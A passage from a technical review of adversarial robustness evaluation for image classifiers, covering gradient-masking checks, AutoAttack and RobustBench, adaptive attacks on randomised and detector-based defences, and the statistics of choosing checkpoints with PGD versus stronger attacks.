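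| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget | The attacker can replace the image completely, so every classifier should fail |
| A larger budget does not lower accuracy | Every change allowed by the smaller budget is still available |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses | A directed search should do better than 100,000 or so random guesses |

The one-step and unlimited-budget checks are the easiest to run because they need only the existing attack code and perhaps a hundred images. The black-box check takes more computation but can reveal gradient masking at the perturbation budget being evaluated.

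Croce and Hein's 2020 results give a rough measure of how well the black-box check works. Of 28 CIFAR-10 models tested at about 8/255, Square Attack beat Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on seven. For six of those seven, the four attacks together cut the published accuracy by more than 11 points, and for the seventh, the cross-entropy attack had failed almost completely. But the check missed two models on which the cross-entropy attack overstated accuracy by 22 and 30 points, because Square Attack did even worse on them. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that the gradients are sound. A small black-box lead is also harder to interpret on MNIST, where Square Attack was the strongest or joint strongest single attack on all nine models.

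Masking can appear without any defence. The researchers behind *Busting the Paper Ballot* trained ordinary classifiers to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. Several of the networks became so confident that their outputs saturated. The table shows accuracy under attack for two ResNet-20 networks, one trained only on clear marks and the other on ambiguous marks as well:

| Attack and loss | Clear marks, 255/255 | Ambiguous marks, 4/255 | Ambiguous marks, 16/255 | Ambiguous marks, 255/255 |
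|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, cross-entropy | 0% | 72.1% | 66.8% | 48.0% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 100% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100% | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| Auto-PGD, margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The network trained on clear marks fails two checks. PGD and Auto-PGD found no adversarial examples even with an unlimited perturbation budget, while a single FGSM step fooled the network on every image. FGSM's success is odd because it should also fail when the gradient is exactly zero. A difference in the attack code may explain it. Whatever the cause, FGSM's adversarial examples prove that the 100% robust accuracy was wrong.

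On the ResNet-20 trained with ambiguous marks, Auto-PGD became weaker as the budget grew, which is another warning sign. Switching to the margin loss removed the problem and changed which model looked best. At 16/255, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gave this network an accuracy of 64.7%, the highest of the six models trained on the same data, and none of the others exceeded 50%. With the margin loss, its accuracy was 0%, tied for the lowest.

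## Testing the chosen model with AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

No attack described so far works well on every model, so a final test needs several. Croce and Hein combined four of them in 2020 and called the result AutoAttack. They fixed every setting in advance, because researchers who tuned attacks for their own defences often tuned them badly. The standard version runs these attacks in order:

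1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for one run of 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
3. A targeted version of FAB, for 100 steps towards each of the same nine classes.
4. Square Attack, for one run of 5,000 queries.

Targeted FAB keeps the computation manageable. Untargeted FAB needs a gradient for every class at every step, which is too much for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

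An image counts as a failure as soon as one attack succeeds, so AutoAttack runs the later attacks only on the remaining images. This saves time without weakening the test.

Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 8,534 of the 10,000 test images correctly before any attack, and 5,700 after Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Targeted Auto-PGD reduced this to at most 5,343, and the final count after all the attacks was 5,342. FAB and Square Attack therefore fooled the network on at most one more image between them, although Square Attack alone needed nearly 27 million forward passes. On a network with useful gradients, those two attacks are mostly a safeguard against gradient masking.

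### What the 2020 evaluation found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and measured lower accuracy than published for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. The remaining model had 52.84% accuracy under AutoAttack and a published accuracy of 52.81%. Its developers had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or up to 36,000 steps per image.

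On its own, the targeted DLR attack lowered robust accuracy below the published figure for 45 models, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack.

A model by Zhang and Xu shows how much cross-entropy can miss. The table compares it with the network from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, which has the same WideResNet-28-10 design:

| | Zhang and Xu | *Unlabeled Data* |
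|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.25% | 89.69% |
| Published accuracy under attack | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 71.40% | 61.74% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 37.54% | 59.54% |
| FAB, targeted | 38.99% | 60.12% |
| Square Attack | 66.88% | 66.63% |
| AutoAttack | 36.45% | 59.53% |

Zhang and Xu's network scored slightly above their figure under the cross-entropy attack, which seemed to confirm it. A developer using that attack to choose between the two networks would have picked Zhang and Xu's, which scored almost ten points higher but was 23 points worse under AutoAttack. Square Attack would not have helped, since the two networks scored almost equally under it.

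Croce and Hein did not present AutoAttack as the strongest possible test. They recommended it as the minimum for any new defence.

### How RobustBench uses it

AutoAttack became the common standard largely through RobustBench, which grew out of AutoAttack's own leaderboard and has since replaced it. RobustBench now lists more than 120 models and offers over 80 of them for download. Its maintainers argue that attacks designed for a single defence take a lot of time and cannot be standardised. They run the same attack on every model instead, and restrict which models can enter. RobustBench requires that a model:

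- has gradients that are generally not zero,
- makes no random choices when it classifies an image, and
- does not run an optimisation loop at test time.

Each rule excludes a kind of model on which a fixed attack is likely to fail. The maintainers also accept results from other attacks, and the leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

In April 2026, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table with 73.71% accuracy at 8/255. The model mentioned at the start as the most robust on RobustBench, with 75.28% under AutoAttack, had dropped to second because a different attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, a network by Wang and colleagues led with 42.66%.

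The leaderboard compares finished models, which differ in architecture, length of training and amount of generated data, as Pan and Yao (2026) point out in *FastAT Benchmark*. A high rank therefore does not show that a model's training method is better. A developer comparing training methods has to hold those three things constant.

### How close AutoAttack comes to the true figure

For a few models, the true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network that came with a proof that at least 93.32% of its test predictions were robust. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two numbers. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack. But the developers of both networks trained them to be easy to verify, which may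 also make them easy to attack.

For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the best available check is to add more attacks. Gowal's group did this with MultiTargeted, and RobustBench lists the results for 11 of their CIFAR-10 models. Adding it lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points, or 1 to 13 of the 10,000 test images. AutoAttack already targets all nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10, so another targeted attack had little to add.

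An attack that needs much less computation than AutoAttack can give nearly the same result on such networks. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested eight CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 with a single gradient attack called GAMA. Accuracies were 0.19 to 0.52 points higher under GAMA than under AutoAttack, and the order of the eight models was the same.

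Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, went further with an attack that was usually slightly stronger than AutoAttack. It lets the change exceed the budget for a while and then brings it back:

1. The attack runs PGD once and ranks the wrong classes by the probabilities the model gives them on the altered image. It then targets the leading ones in turn.
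2. For each target, it takes up to 150 signed steps. The step size α starts at ε/2 and halves every 30 steps.
3. During the first 10 of every 30 steps, the limit on the change is ε + α instead of ε. With a budget of 8/255, the change can therefore reach 12/255 at first.
4. Two-thirds of the way through each block of 30, the limit drops to ε − α for one step, which acts as a partial restart. For the remaining steps it is ε.
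5. After every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to the real budget and checks whether the model misclassifies that copy.

Because of the last step, every adversarial example it reports is within the threat model.

Pan and colleagues tested 105 RobustBench models, and their attack gave lower accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of them. The differences were small: of the 50 models they list results for, 47 differed by no more than 0.3 points between the two attacks, and the largest gap was 0.71. On one CIFAR-10 network, the new attack succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and on 18 more. They ran AutoAttack on those 18 images with 100 different random seeds, and it failed on 10 of the images with every seed.

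The new attack reduced computation much more than it increased attack strength. On average, it needed 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes. Pan and colleagues estimate that AutoAttack takes about 115 and 177 hours to test the two top-ranked CIFAR-10 models on a single V100 graphics processor, so a developer might run a strong test only if it requires less computation.

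Going outside the budget explains little of the saving. When Pan and colleagues removed that part of their attack, accuracy on six leading models rose by only 0.12 to 0.27 points and stayed within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's figure. Most of the saving probably comes from using a margin loss on a few well-chosen targets and leaving out Square Attack and FAB.

That omission matters when a model masks its gradients. Pan and Yao ran both attacks on networks from about 20 fast training methods, with three training runs for each. The two attacks usually agreed closely, but for a single-step method called ELLE on CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 32.46% under AutoAttack (standard deviation 25.27 points) and 39.77% under constraint relaxation (12.77 points). These numbers are consistent with two runs at about 47% under both attacks and one collapsed run at roughly 3% under AutoAttack and 25% under constraint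 relaxation. Constraint relaxation is therefore a reasonable substitute for AutoAttack on ordinary adversarially trained networks, but a developer who suspects gradient masking still needs the full AutoAttack set.

### Models that need an attack of their own

A tester designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence after studying how that defence works. Athalye and colleagues' attacks on masked gradients were adaptive, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* later showed that 13 more published defences were weaker than their developers had reported.

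Four cases in RobustBench's tables are especially useful for model selection. Each takes a robust network and adds a component intended to make it more robust. Three use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. The fourth uses a neural ODE, a block that processes features by solving a differential equation.

| Base network and addition | Base network, AutoAttack | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, lowest known |
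|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| WideResNet-70-16 with neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Every addition appeared to improve the score by one to five points when tested with AutoAttack alone. Under the best known attack, each of the four modified networks scored lower than the network it was built on. A developer using AutoAttack to decide whether to keep the addition would have made the wrong choice in all four cases.

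The attacks that exposed this were fairly simple. For MeanSparse, the testers ran both versions of Auto-PGD but replaced the added operation with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. For the neural ODE, they added adversarial examples made on the base network. Testing such examples is worthwhile whenever a developer modifies an existing model, since the base network is already available and the test takes only one forward pass per image. Constraint relaxation, a stronger general-purpose attack, was not enough on the RaWideResNet with MeanSparse, where it gave a robust accuracy of 71.85%, nearly three points above the lowest known figure.

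Some models break RobustBench's rules outright, and for these a standard AutoAttack score says little.

**Randomness.** For a randomised model, the tester averages the gradient over many random choices, as Athalye and colleagues did, using a method called expectation over transformation. Writing $r_j$ for one set of random choices, Croce and Hein used

$$g=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\nabla L(x+\delta;\,r_j)$$

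as the gradient for each step of Auto-PGD. They changed Square Attack in the same way, so that it kept a square only if the loss improved on average over 20 forward passes. They then repeated the final classification five times, because the same altered image can fool the model on one run and not on the next.

The averaged attacks gave lower accuracy than published in all nine cases of randomised defences tested, by more than 10 points in seven. ME-Net, the masking defence, had a published accuracy of 52.8% when combined with adversarial training. The attacks reduced it to 26.3% on 1,000 images.

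Scores from this procedure do not belong in the same ranking as ordinary AutoAttack scores. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network whose internal units behave like coupled oscillators with random starting states. Under AutoAttack's version for randomised models, with 20 samples per gradient, it reached 76.63% at 8/255, which is higher than the leading figure on RobustBench, although the network never trained on adversarial examples. They treat the RobustBench figures as context, not as a direct comparison. They also ran Square Attack, transfer attacks and PGD with up to 100 steps to check for gradient masking. Until someone designs an attack for the oscillators, 76.63% is a much less certain upper bound than 73.71% is for Bartoldson and colleagues' network.

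**Detectors.** Some systems reject inputs that look suspicious, so the attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector with the same image. AutoAttack aims only for a wrong label and has no reason to avoid detection. Suppose the detector computes a score $D$ and rejects an image when $D$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. An adaptive attack can then maximise

$$\min\Big(\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y,\ \ \tau-D(x+\delta)\Big),$$

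which is positive exactly when the label is wrong and the detector accepts the image. At each step, the attack works on whichever condition is further from being met. If the two scores have very different scales, the tester should rescale them first.

A purifier tries to remove the adversarial change from an image before the classifier sees it. The tester has to attack the purifier and the classifier together, as with the ImageNet denoiser that Uesato and colleagues broke. Newer purifiers often use diffusion models, which add random noise and remove it over many steps. The tester has to average over the noise and backpropagate through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory and computation. Shortening this calculation may produce a poor gradient and lead the tester to overstate the model's robustness.

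Models with test-time adaptation update their weights or internal statistics using the images they are asked to classify. An attack that holds the weights fixed therefore targets a different model from the one that gives the answer. A proper test repeats the adaptation after each attack step. The threat model must also specify whether the attacker controls only one image or the whole batch, because the other images affect the update.

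Running a standard attack for longer sometimes exposes a weak defence before anyone designs a new attack, as Square Attack did with Xiao and colleagues' network. RobustBench now lists that network at 7.40% robust accuracy, after one restart of Auto-PGD and 30 of Square Attack. It also cites an adaptive attack that left a different network with the same defence at 0.16%.

### When AutoAttack is too strong

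AutoAttack can be too strong to compare models that have no adversarial training. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.0% under AutoAttack. If most ordinary networks score close to zero at that perturbation budget, the test cannot show which of them is slightly more robust.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had to compare many such networks. They rated 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine qualities, including accuracy, fairness between classes and adversarial robustness. For the last of these they used FGSM and PGD and calculated

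$$\frac{\sqrt{A_{\mathrm{FGSM}}\times A_{\mathrm{PGD}}}}{A_{\mathrm{clean}}},$$

where each $A$ is the accuracy under that attack or on unaltered images. A model with 80% accuracy on unaltered images, 20% under FGSM and 5% under PGD would score 0.125. Dividing by the ordinary accuracy keeps a model from ranking highly just because it is better at recognising objects.

Hesse and colleagues also compared this measure with AutoAttack and reached very similar conclusions, so the choice of attack seems to have mattered little for the broad trends they studied. It could matter more when choosing between two particular models, because FGSM can fail on a network for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as overshooting.

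It is safer to tell weak models apart by reducing the perturbation budget than by weakening the attack. A strong attack at 1/255 may leave one network with 30% accuracy and another with 10%, even if both score zero at 8/255. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) does this by running AutoAttack at several l-infinity budgets on 1,024 validation images for each model.

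## Choosing the attack to run at every epoch

Papers usually report robustness against AutoAttack, but most published protocols select checkpoints with PGD, using 10 to 40 steps. The reasons for using PGD are mostly practical, and are little evidence of whether it picks the right checkpoint.

### Why short PGD became the default

Selecting checkpoints with an attack is a fairly recent practice. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) listed the settings behind 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10. Only two of them stopped training early, including Rice and colleagues' work on robust overfitting. Pang and colleagues made early stopping their default and reported the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy. Wang and colleagues kept the practice in 2023, partly for consistency with that earlier work, and Bartoldson and colleagues followed Wang and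 colleagues' approach to training.

PGD was convenient because anyone who trained with PGD-10 could run the same function on validation images. Pang and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 for both training and evaluation, and the only difference was that evaluation had five restarts.

PGD also has few settings. Once the threat model fixes the budget, the developer chooses only the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts and perhaps the loss. AutoAttack has even fewer settings, so this simplicity favors PGD only over attacks that need tuning.

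Changing the selection attack also makes results harder to compare with earlier papers, because it adds another possible explanation for any difference in accuracy. Even small changes in training can have a large effect. Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay, a setting that penalises large weights, could lower accuracy under attack by more than seven points. To keep results comparable, Pan and Yao apply a single selection rule to more than 20 training methods.

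The last reason is compute, which the next part works out. All of these reasons would hold equally well if short PGD chose badly.

Some protocols use different attacks for different selection steps. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) used PGD-20 to pick the epoch, then Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss to compare training runs.

| Protocol | Training | Rule for choosing the checkpoint |
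|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, 2020 | PGD-10 | Highest PGD-10 accuracy |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | PGD-10 | Highest PGD-40 accuracy on 1,024 images, then the better of two runs |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | TRADES, ten steps | Highest PGD-40 accuracy on a validation set |
| Brooks and colleagues, 2025 | Losses that push the decision boundary away from each image | Highest PGD-20 accuracy on 1,024 images |
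| Pan and Yao, 2026 | Mostly single-step attacks | Highest PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 images, or 2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet |

Of these rules, Wang and colleagues' was used for the highest-ranked networks, which are first on CIFAR-100 and fifth on CIFAR-10 in RobustBench's April 2026 tables. The rule is three years old, as is much of the leaderboard. According to Bunzel, the newest CIFAR-10 models on it date from 2024.

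Bartoldson and colleagues, who hold first place on CIFAR-10, also used PGD to choose the batch size and learning rate. They trained preliminary models with different settings and kept the settings that gave the highest test accuracy under PGD with the margin loss. Choosing settings by test accuracy biases the results, but the bias is probably minor because they compared few settings on 10,000 test images.

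### What one image costs

Counting attack steps understates the difference in compute between PGD and AutoAttack, because AutoAttack's Square Attack uses no gradients. Bartoldson and colleagues instead measure attacks in forward passes. They count an attack's backward pass as about equal to a forward pass, because it needs the gradient only for the image and not for the weights. One PGD step therefore counts as two forward passes.

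With the standard settings, an image that survives all of AutoAttack goes through about 1,900 gradient steps, and Square Attack adds 5,000 forward passes.

| Attack on one surviving image | Gradient steps | Extra forward passes | Total in forward passes | Multiple of PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| PGD-20 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 2 |
| PGD-40 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 4 |
| PGD-20, five restarts | 100 | 0 | 200 | 10 |
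| AutoAttack | 1,900 | 5,000 | 8,800 | 440 |

The totals leave out small steps, such as the final check of the label. AutoAttack takes much less computation on images that the model misclassifies early, so it runs longest on the most robust checkpoints, which are the ones a developer most needs to compare.

Bartoldson and colleagues count about 27 forward passes per image for one update of ten-step TRADES, so an epoch of training on 49,000 CIFAR-10 images takes about 1.3 million passes. Testing 1,000 validation images with PGD-10 takes 20,000 passes, or 1.5% as many. If half of those images survive AutoAttack, the attack takes about 4.4 million passes on the survivors alone, more than three epochs of training require. Wang and colleagues called AutoAttack time-consuming and ran it only at the epoch that PGD-40 had picked and at the last one.

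Validation adds a larger share of compute when training is single-step. One attack step and one weight update take about as much compute as five forward passes per image, or 245,000 per epoch. Running PGD-10 on 1,000 images then adds 8% to each epoch's compute, and PGD-40 adds 33%.

An attack that needs little compute lets a developer test more checkpoints, so they are less likely to miss the best epoch. Testing about 220 checkpoints with PGD-10 takes as much compute as one AutoAttack run on 1,000 images.

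### How many validation images

An accuracy measured on a sample of images varies with the sample. If the true accuracy under attack is $p$ and the sample has $n$ images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 50% accuracy on 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.6 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 53%. That seems too imprecise for choosing between checkpoints one point apart.

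The comparison is more precise than the individual scores, as long as both checkpoints face the same images. Every image that both classify correctly, or both get wrong, cancels out of the difference. Only the disagreements count. Let $b$ be the share of images on which only the first checkpoint survives the attack, and $c$ the share on which only the second does. The difference in accuracy is $b-c$, with a standard error of

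$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose $b$ is 5% and $c$ is 3%. On 1,000 shared images, the standard error of the two-point difference is 0.9 points. With a separate set of 1,000 images for each checkpoint, it would be 2.2 points, which is larger than the difference.

| Validation images | Error of one score at 50% | Error of a difference, separate images | Error of a difference, same images |
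|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The last column assumes the checkpoints disagree on 8% of images. Neighbouring epochs probably disagree on fewer, and a developer can check by saving the result for each image instead of just the average. PGD's random start also adds some noise. In one analysis, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* removes this noise by fixing the random seed, so PGD-10 starts from the same altered images at every checkpoint.

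A validation set of 1,000 images is therefore large enough to detect an eight-point decline but not a one-point difference. At 8% disagreement, reducing the standard error to half a point takes about 3,200 images. Those images have to come out of the training set, and networks trained without extra data are already short of images. Larger sets also take more compute to attack, although attacking 3,200 images with PGD-10 still takes less than attacking 1,000 with PGD-40.

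### Why the winning score is too high

The bias from picking the highest score depends on the noise and the number of checkpoints. If 100 checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 50% and each was tested on its own 1,000 images, the highest score would be about 54% on average, because the highest of 100 independent normal errors is on average 2.5 standard errors above zero.

Evaluating every checkpoint on the same images reduces this bias. If the validation set is easy, all the scores rise together and the choice is unaffected. Only the error specific to each checkpoint still contributes. In the example with 8% disagreement, that error has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the best of 100 checkpoints would score about 1.6 points too high. The bias should be smaller in real runs, because neighbouring checkpoints make similar errors and many checkpoints are too weak to be selected.

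The bias grows slowly with the size of the search. A sweep of 20 training runs with 100 checkpoints each takes the maximum of 2,000 scores, which would raise the bias in this example from 1.6 to about 2.2 points.

A checkpoint with an inflated score can still be a good choice. If all 100 checkpoints are equally robust, any of them will do. When the true differences between checkpoints are about as large as the noise, a slightly worse checkpoint can get the highest score. In Rice and colleagues' run, the decline was far larger than the noise, so 1,000 images were enough.

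Evaluating on more images reduces only the sampling error. If PGD fails on a checkpoint because the checkpoint's gradients are misleading, it will overestimate the checkpoint's robustness whether it runs on 1,000 images or 100,000.

### How well short PGD ranks checkpoints

The most direct check is to run both attacks on the same checkpoints. Wang and colleagues did so for eight CIFAR-10 runs of different lengths, two without generated images and six with 20 million. The table shows how test accuracy changed from the selected checkpoint to the last one:

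| Generated images | Epochs | Change under PGD-40 (points) | Change under AutoAttack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | −9.02 | −9.68 |
| None | 800 | −8.11 | −8.55 |
| 20 million | 400 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| 20 million | 800 | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| 20 million | 1,200 | +0.19 | +0.29 |
| 20 million | 1,600 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| 20 million | 2,000 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| 20 million | 2,400 | −0.04 | −0.01 |

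The two attacks agree on the better checkpoint in seven of the eight runs. Most of the differences are too small for that count to be strong evidence, and almost any working attack would reveal a nine-point fall. A more useful result is that PGD-40 gave accuracies 0.7 to 1.3 points higher than AutoAttack on all 16 checkpoints, because an error that stays nearly constant hardly affects the ranking.

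Their comparison of training settings supports the same conclusion. They trained networks with seven values of β, the weight that TRADES puts on stable predictions. The seven networks ranked in the same order under PGD-40 and AutoAttack, even though six of them were within 0.35 points of each other under AutoAttack. The order differed in one other comparison. A network trained on images made with 10 denoising steps scored 66.21% under PGD-40, well above the 64.61% for 20 steps, but it scored half a point lower than the 20-step network under AutoAttack. The 66.21% may be a misprint, because a second type of generator showed no such jump.

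This is good evidence for using a 40-step attack, but perhaps not with the usual cross-entropy loss. Bartoldson and colleagues used the margin loss for their own PGD-40 and, citing Wang and colleagues, said its results were about one point above AutoAttack's. Wang and colleagues' figures show the same gap. They probably used the margin loss too, because cross-entropy left a gap of about three points on a similar CIFAR-10 network in Al-Najjar and Jelasity's tests.

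The most favourable evidence for cross-entropy concerns images. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) examined which of 500 validation images each network could still classify under attack, and compared the images' order of difficulty under PGD-20 with five restarts to their order under AutoAttack. For the same network, the two orders had a Kendall's tau of 0.984, on a scale where 1 means the orders match and values near 0 mean they are unrelated.

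Some of this agreement comes from images that are hard for any network. Under AutoAttack, 16 healthy networks agreed with each other at 0.82 on average, and a baseline that used only image difficulty, without an attack, reached 0.79. Both are much lower than 0.984. Within one healthy network, PGD-20 with restarts finds nearly the same weak images as AutoAttack for a small fraction of the compute.

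To choose a checkpoint, the developer has to know how many images fail, and the order of difficulty does not give that number. Suppose 1,000 images, ranked from most to least fragile, have the same order for two checkpoints under both PGD and AutoAttack. PGD fools the first 460 images on checkpoint A and the first 440 on checkpoint B. AutoAttack fools the first 500 on A and the first 520 on B. B's robust accuracy is then two points higher than A's under PGD but two points lower under AutoAttack, even though the order is the same.

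A milder version of this appears in the same paper's own results. It trained four CIFAR-10 networks with one method and different random seeds, and tested each on the full test set:

| Seed | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.43% | 54.74% | 54.60% | 50.19% |
| 1 | 55.18% | 54.58% | 54.43% | 50.40% |
| 2 | 55.20% | 54.65% | 54.52% | 50.61% |
| 3 | 55.67% | 55.05% | 54.98% | 50.60% |

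Seed 0 ranks second under every version of PGD but last under AutoAttack. PGD-10 overstated accuracy by 4.6 to 5.2 points, and that spread is larger than the differences between the networks. Selecting a network by PGD would still have worked here, because seed 3 leads under PGD and is within 0.01 points of the best under AutoAttack.

Going from 10 steps to 50 took five times the compute, lowered all four scores by 0.7 to 0.8 points, and left their order unchanged. On healthy networks like these, a developer with spare compute would probably gain more from extra validation images or the margin loss.

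All of this evidence comes from networks trained on adversarial examples. Brooks and colleagues mostly used a different kind of loss, which estimates each image's distance to the decision boundary with a linear approximation and trains the network to increase it. They chose epochs with PGD-20 and runs with Auto-PGD, and ended up with a network that kept 49.26% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0.13% under AutoAttack.

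## When a weak attack ranks training methods wrongly

Attacks can overstate a network's robustness, and Brooks and colleagues' network is an extreme case. This leads to a wrong choice only when an attack overstates some candidates' robustness more than others', and these differences tend to be largest between networks trained by different methods.

### How much a wrong choice can lose

Let $R(m)$ be the robust accuracy of model $m$ and $S(m)$ its accuracy under the selection attack. The gap between them is

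$$G(m)=S(m)-R(m).$$

This is the quantity that Uesato and colleagues call obscurity, written in terms of accuracy. Suppose the developer keeps model $a$, which has the highest score, while model $b$ is the most robust. Substituting $R=S-G$ gives the robustness lost:

$$R(b)-R(a)=\big[G(a)-G(b)\big]-\big[S(a)-S(b)\big]\ \le\ G(a)-G(b).$$

The inequality holds because $a$ has the highest score, so $S(a)-S(b)$ cannot be negative. The loss is therefore at most the chosen model's gap minus the best model's gap. In the earlier example, the two checkpoints have robust accuracies of 50% and 45% and scores of 53% and 55%, so their gaps are 3 and 10 points. The bound is 7 points, and subtracting the chosen checkpoint's two-point lead in score gives the actual loss of 5 points.

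A candidate's gap is how much higher it scores under the weak attack than under the strong one. Choosing by the weak attack can lose at most the largest gap minus the smallest, so it loses nothing when all the gaps are equal, however large they are. Wang and colleagues' 16 checkpoints all scored between 0.7 and 1.3 points higher under PGD-40 than under AutoAttack, so choosing among them by PGD-40 could lose at most about 0.6 points.

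Nobody knows $R$ exactly, so in practice evaluators use accuracy under a much stronger attack instead. The algebra stays the same, but the loss is then measured in accuracy under that attack. When selection and testing use different images, the gap also includes sampling error.

The score is the sum of $R$ and $G$, so choosing the highest score favours a large gap as much as it favours robustness.

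### A reversal among six training methods

Gowal and colleagues published the numbers needed to work this out for a real choice. They trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 in six ways. The weight updates followed either plain adversarial training or TRADES, and the training attack maximised cross-entropy, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) or the margin loss. They then tested each network with PGD-40 on the margin loss and with their much stronger reporting attacks:

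| Weight updates | Loss in the training attack | PGD-40 | Reporting attacks | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Margin | 54.72% | 48.79% | 5.93 |
| TRADES | Margin | 54.47% | 51.28% | 3.19 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 54.19% | 52.76% | 1.43 |
| Plain | Cross-entropy | 53.87% | 50.80% | 3.07 |
| TRADES | KL | 53.85% | 51.91% | 1.94 |
| Plain | KL | 50.67% | 48.53% | 2.14 |

A developer choosing by PGD-40 would keep the first network, which ranks fifth of six under the reporting attacks. TRADES with cross-entropy ranks first under those attacks. The loss from choosing the wrong network is at most 5.93 − 1.43 = 4.50 points. Subtracting the first network's 0.53-point lead under PGD-40 gives the actual loss, 3.97 points. That is far more than the variation between runs, since the accuracy of the plain cross-entropy version had a standard deviation of 0.23 points when Gowal and colleagues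 trained it ten times.

The top five networks score within 0.87 points of each other under PGD-40. Picking one of them at random would have lost 1.65 points on average, less than half as much as picking the one with the highest score.

PGD-40 also ranked the methods wrongly with 500,000 extra images. Plain training with the margin loss again came first under PGD-40, at 61.53%, but this time it came last under the reporting attacks, at 55.18%. Standard TRADES (with KL) ranked fifth under PGD-40, at 61.11%, and first under the reporting attacks, at 59.45%. Choosing the method by PGD-40 would therefore have lost 4.27 points of accuracy under the reporting attacks, against a bound of 4.69.

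In both cases, the winning network had trained against an attack that maximised the margin loss, which PGD-40 also maximised. Gowal and colleagues concluded that training with the margin loss causes noticeable gradient masking. So although the margin loss is usually the stronger choice for the selection attack, it can fail on a network that has trained against it. PGD with cross-entropy might have exposed the problem, but the published table does not include it.

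Each of the six networks is the checkpoint from its training run that scored best on validation images under PGD-40. The table is therefore evidence about choosing between training methods, but only indirect evidence about choosing an epoch within a run. Selecting checkpoints with PGD-40 may have contributed to the result, since another epoch of the margin-loss run could have been more robust than the one selected.

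### How training can widen the gap

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the examples that its own attack finds. A network can lower this loss by becoming robust, which raises $R$, or by making the attack fail to find adversarial examples, which raises $G$ for that attack and similar ones. Researchers also select for higher $R$ or $G$ when they try many versions of a method and publish the one with the highest PGD score.

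Gowal and colleagues reported their largest gap between accuracy under weak and strong attacks for MART, which uses a loss that treats correctly classified and misclassified images differently. The large MART network mentioned earlier, trained with extra images, fell from 71.08% under a weak attack to 60.63% under a strong one, a gap of 10.45 points. MART networks tended to mask gradients against weak attacks such as PGD-20. Under strong attacks, MART reached 51.93% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone, about the same as TRADES, and 58.25% with extra images, slightly below plain training.

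The best network in the same study had 65.88% accuracy under AutoAttack. PGD-20 would have ranked the MART network above it unless the best network's accuracy was more than 5.2 points higher under PGD-20 than under AutoAttack. A developer who chose the MART network on that basis would have lost more than five points of robustness. Gowal and colleagues therefore advise using attacks stronger than PGD-20 on both the test set and the validation images used for early stopping.

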